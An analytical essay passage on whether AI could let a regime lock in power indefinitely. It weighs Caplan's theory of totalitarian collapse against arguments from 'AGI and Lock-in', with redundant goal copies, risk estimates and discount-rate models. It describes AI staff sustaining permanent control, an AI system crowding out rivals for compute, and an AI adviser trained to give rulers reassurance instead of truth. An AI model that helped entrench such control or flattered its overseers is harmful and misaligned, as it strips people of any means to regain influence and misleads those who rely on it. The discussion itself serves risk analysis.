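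Caplan argues that past totalitarian regimes ended either in military defeat or because a successor relaxed control. He thinks freer countries contributed a lot to the second outcome, because a regime that wants to keep up with them has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn undermines their faith in the system. In his 2005 summary on Econlib, he concludes that the main technological danger is anything that helps with succession, and the main political danger is movement towards world government. A regime that covered the world would have no rivals to keep up with or be compared with. 80,000 Hours lists surveillance, behavioural engineering and life extension for leaders among the technologies that worry Caplan.

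North Korea does not fit the theory well. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, yet he kept the system he inherited. Knowing about freer countries evidently does not lead every heir to reform, particularly one who might not survive reform. The case also suggests that Caplan underestimates how long such a regime can last among freer neighbours, so a world without such neighbours may differ less from the past than he supposes.

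Even a ruler who never aged could be murdered. A more radical possibility than extending rulers' lives is to replace a succession of human rulers with something that does not need successors. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "lock-in" to mean a state in which important features of society, such as who holds power, stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He concedes that his case for it is "pretty hand-wavy" and points to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

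In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman argue at length that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and build institutions that competently pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. An institution staffed by AI systems need not lose its staff to old age. It can store its goals digitally, keep copies in many places and compare them regularly, so neither gradual drift nor a local disaster changes them.

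| Cause of collapse | What might remove it, for Caplan | What might remove it, for Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | A single world government | An institution with unchallenged military and economic power |
| The ruler's death | Longer lives | AI systems that do not age |
| Successors with other aims | No freer country to learn from | Stored goals and restored copies |
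| Plots and uprisings | Surveillance and behavioural engineering | AI staff that share the institution's goals |

Keeping and comparing several copies of a ruler's goals makes them much less likely to be corrupted. If a record of the goals has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted each year, a single copy has a 63% chance of corruption within a millennium. With three copies, compared every year and repaired by majority vote, the chance falls to about 0.3%, and with five copies to about 0.001%.

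This works only if the copies fail independently. A mistake in the original record would be in every copy, and repairs would preserve it. Whoever runs the comparison could also alter all the copies together. Storing a goal is also easier than knowing what it requires. A ruler who told an AI system to protect the nation might leave no instructions for a time when nations no longer exist. The system would then have to interpret its goal, and its interpretation could change even though the record did not. A system that never learned would avoid that problem, but it would handle new dangers badly.

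The ruler would also have to trust the system more than any ruler has trusted a subordinate, since nobody would be left to correct it after the ruler's death. The experiments on AI staff so far give little reason for such trust. *AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what would be feasible if AI systems reliably pursued the goals their makers gave them, so this doubt concerns its premise and doesn't affect the rest of the argument. Someone might also choose not to lock anything in. An institution that kept debating its values could still change them, even after removing every other source of instability.

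Estimates of how likely this is differ widely, partly because they are about different events. In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. That is a less extreme claim than permanence. If regimes had a 0.1% chance of collapse each year, 37% would last a thousand years, so a 14% chance that one emerges would be enough to produce Caplan's figure. 80,000 Hours considers regimes that last many millennia or for ever, and puts the chance at less than 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a more than 50% chance that present trends lead to stable autocracy by default. It relies on a simulation in which the time to intervene runs out around 2027, and says it expects to be wrong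 in specific ways. None of these numbers deserves much weight, but their wide range shows how much depends on the duration someone has in mind and on whether they think anyone will try to prevent it.

How bad such a regime would be depends on whether people could recover from it, as well as on how long it lasted. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, distinguishes a dystopia that destroys humanity's prospects from a dark age that leaves them open once it ends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. Even prosperous people can meet this definition. A regime that lasted two centuries and left nobody able to govern themselves could do more lasting harm than one that lasted five centuries but whose subjects kept their skills, their records and some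 land.

### Whether domination destroys what it feeds on

Even a ruler with no rivals, no disloyal staff and no intention of giving up power might eventually fall by using up what the regime depends on. This could happen in a society of equally intelligent AI systems that share a limited supply of computing power and learn from one another's different approaches. One system might get slightly ahead and use its lead to acquire more computing power. As it crowds out the others, it also loses the variety of ideas it had been learning from. The others are harmed first, and the damage may be irreversible by the time it reaches the leader. The leader may foresee this and carry on anyway, because the harm falls on others for a long time.

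The last step depends on how patient the leader is. Suppose a ruler with an income of 70 a year can add 10 a year by overusing a resource, but doing so will leave no income after sixty years. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra income is worth about 190 today and the later loss only about 70, so the ruler overuses the resource. At 1%, the extra income is worth about 450 and the loss more than 3,800, so the ruler conserves it. A risk of overthrow has the same effect as impatience, so an insecure dictator has reason to plunder. A ruler who expects to stay in power for ten thousand years has nearly the opposite incentive, and once that ruler owns everything, few other people are left to bear the losses.

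A ruler can lose something by removing rivals and still keep power, and doesn't have to eliminate everyone who is useful. If independent minds produce useful ideas, the ruler can tolerate some independence in science or business while keeping control of the army and the data centres, or run many differently trained AI systems to produce the variety artificially. These might be poor substitutes for real rivals, in which case progress would slow or perhaps stop. That would matter to the regime's survival only if a competitor were still advancing or the regime needed a discovery it had failed to make.

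A world regime would face new diseases, ecological damage and faults in its own machines. If it made a serious mistake, there would be no independent society to avoid the same mistake and show a better way. In 1933 a German physicist could leave for Britain or the United States, and both countries benefited. Under a single world regime, the physicist would have nowhere to go. A fatal error by the regime would bring down everything that depended on it, rather than just one power centre among several.

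The argument is therefore better evidence that concentrated power is costly and unstable than that it corrects itself. Even a collapse may not disperse power. Within a few years of the fall of Qin, the Han ruled much of the same territory with much of the same law.

### Whether secure rulers become kinder

A more hopeful view is that complete security would make a ruler better. Historical rulers did much of their harm because they feared being overthrown, competed for wealth, and didn't know what their own officials were doing. A ruler whom nobody could threaten, and who had a truthful and highly capable AI adviser, would have none of these reasons to do harm. Generosity would also cost such a ruler almost nothing. If the economy grew to a thousand times its present size, giving away just 1% of it would distribute ten times what the whole world produces now. Over decades of safe reflection,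 the ruler might also come to care more about other people and decide to share power.

Part of this fits the evidence. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler with less to fear from losing power has less reason to kill opponents or choose mediocre advisers. Bad information has also made many disasters worse. In Mao's China, for example, officials reported nonexistent harvests while people starved.

Caplan's account of totalitarian brutality suggests the opposite. If these governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, then security would have removed only a small part of their motive for it. Rulers who wanted to remake human nature would have had more freedom to try. Someone who has just eliminated every other power centre is also unlikely to be an average person, for the reason Caplan gives about revolutions. And a ruler can ask an AI adviser for reassurance instead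 of the truth, or train it to give only reassurance. No historical ruler has been entirely secure, so nobody can check directly how complete security would change one.

Kindness would also have a mixed effect on how long the concentration lasts. A kind ruler creates fewer grievances and needs fewer police. In the opening calculation, if the holding cost falls from 30 to 10 a year, the value of keeping control rises from 1,000 to 1,286, while the value of sharing stays at 800. A selfish ruler who governs mildly to stay safe would therefore have less reason to give up power than one who governs by terror. A ruler would give up power only if they thought other people ought to have a say and valued that more than control.

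Some rulers might choose to share power, but the longer power stays concentrated, the less reason their subjects have to hope for this. Suppose that nine out of ten possible rulers would have a 2% chance each year of permanently sharing power, and that the tenth never would. At the start, there is a 10% chance that the person in control will never share power. If power is still concentrated after a century, that chance has risen to 46%, and after two centuries to 86%, because most of the rulers who were willing to share power would have done so by then.
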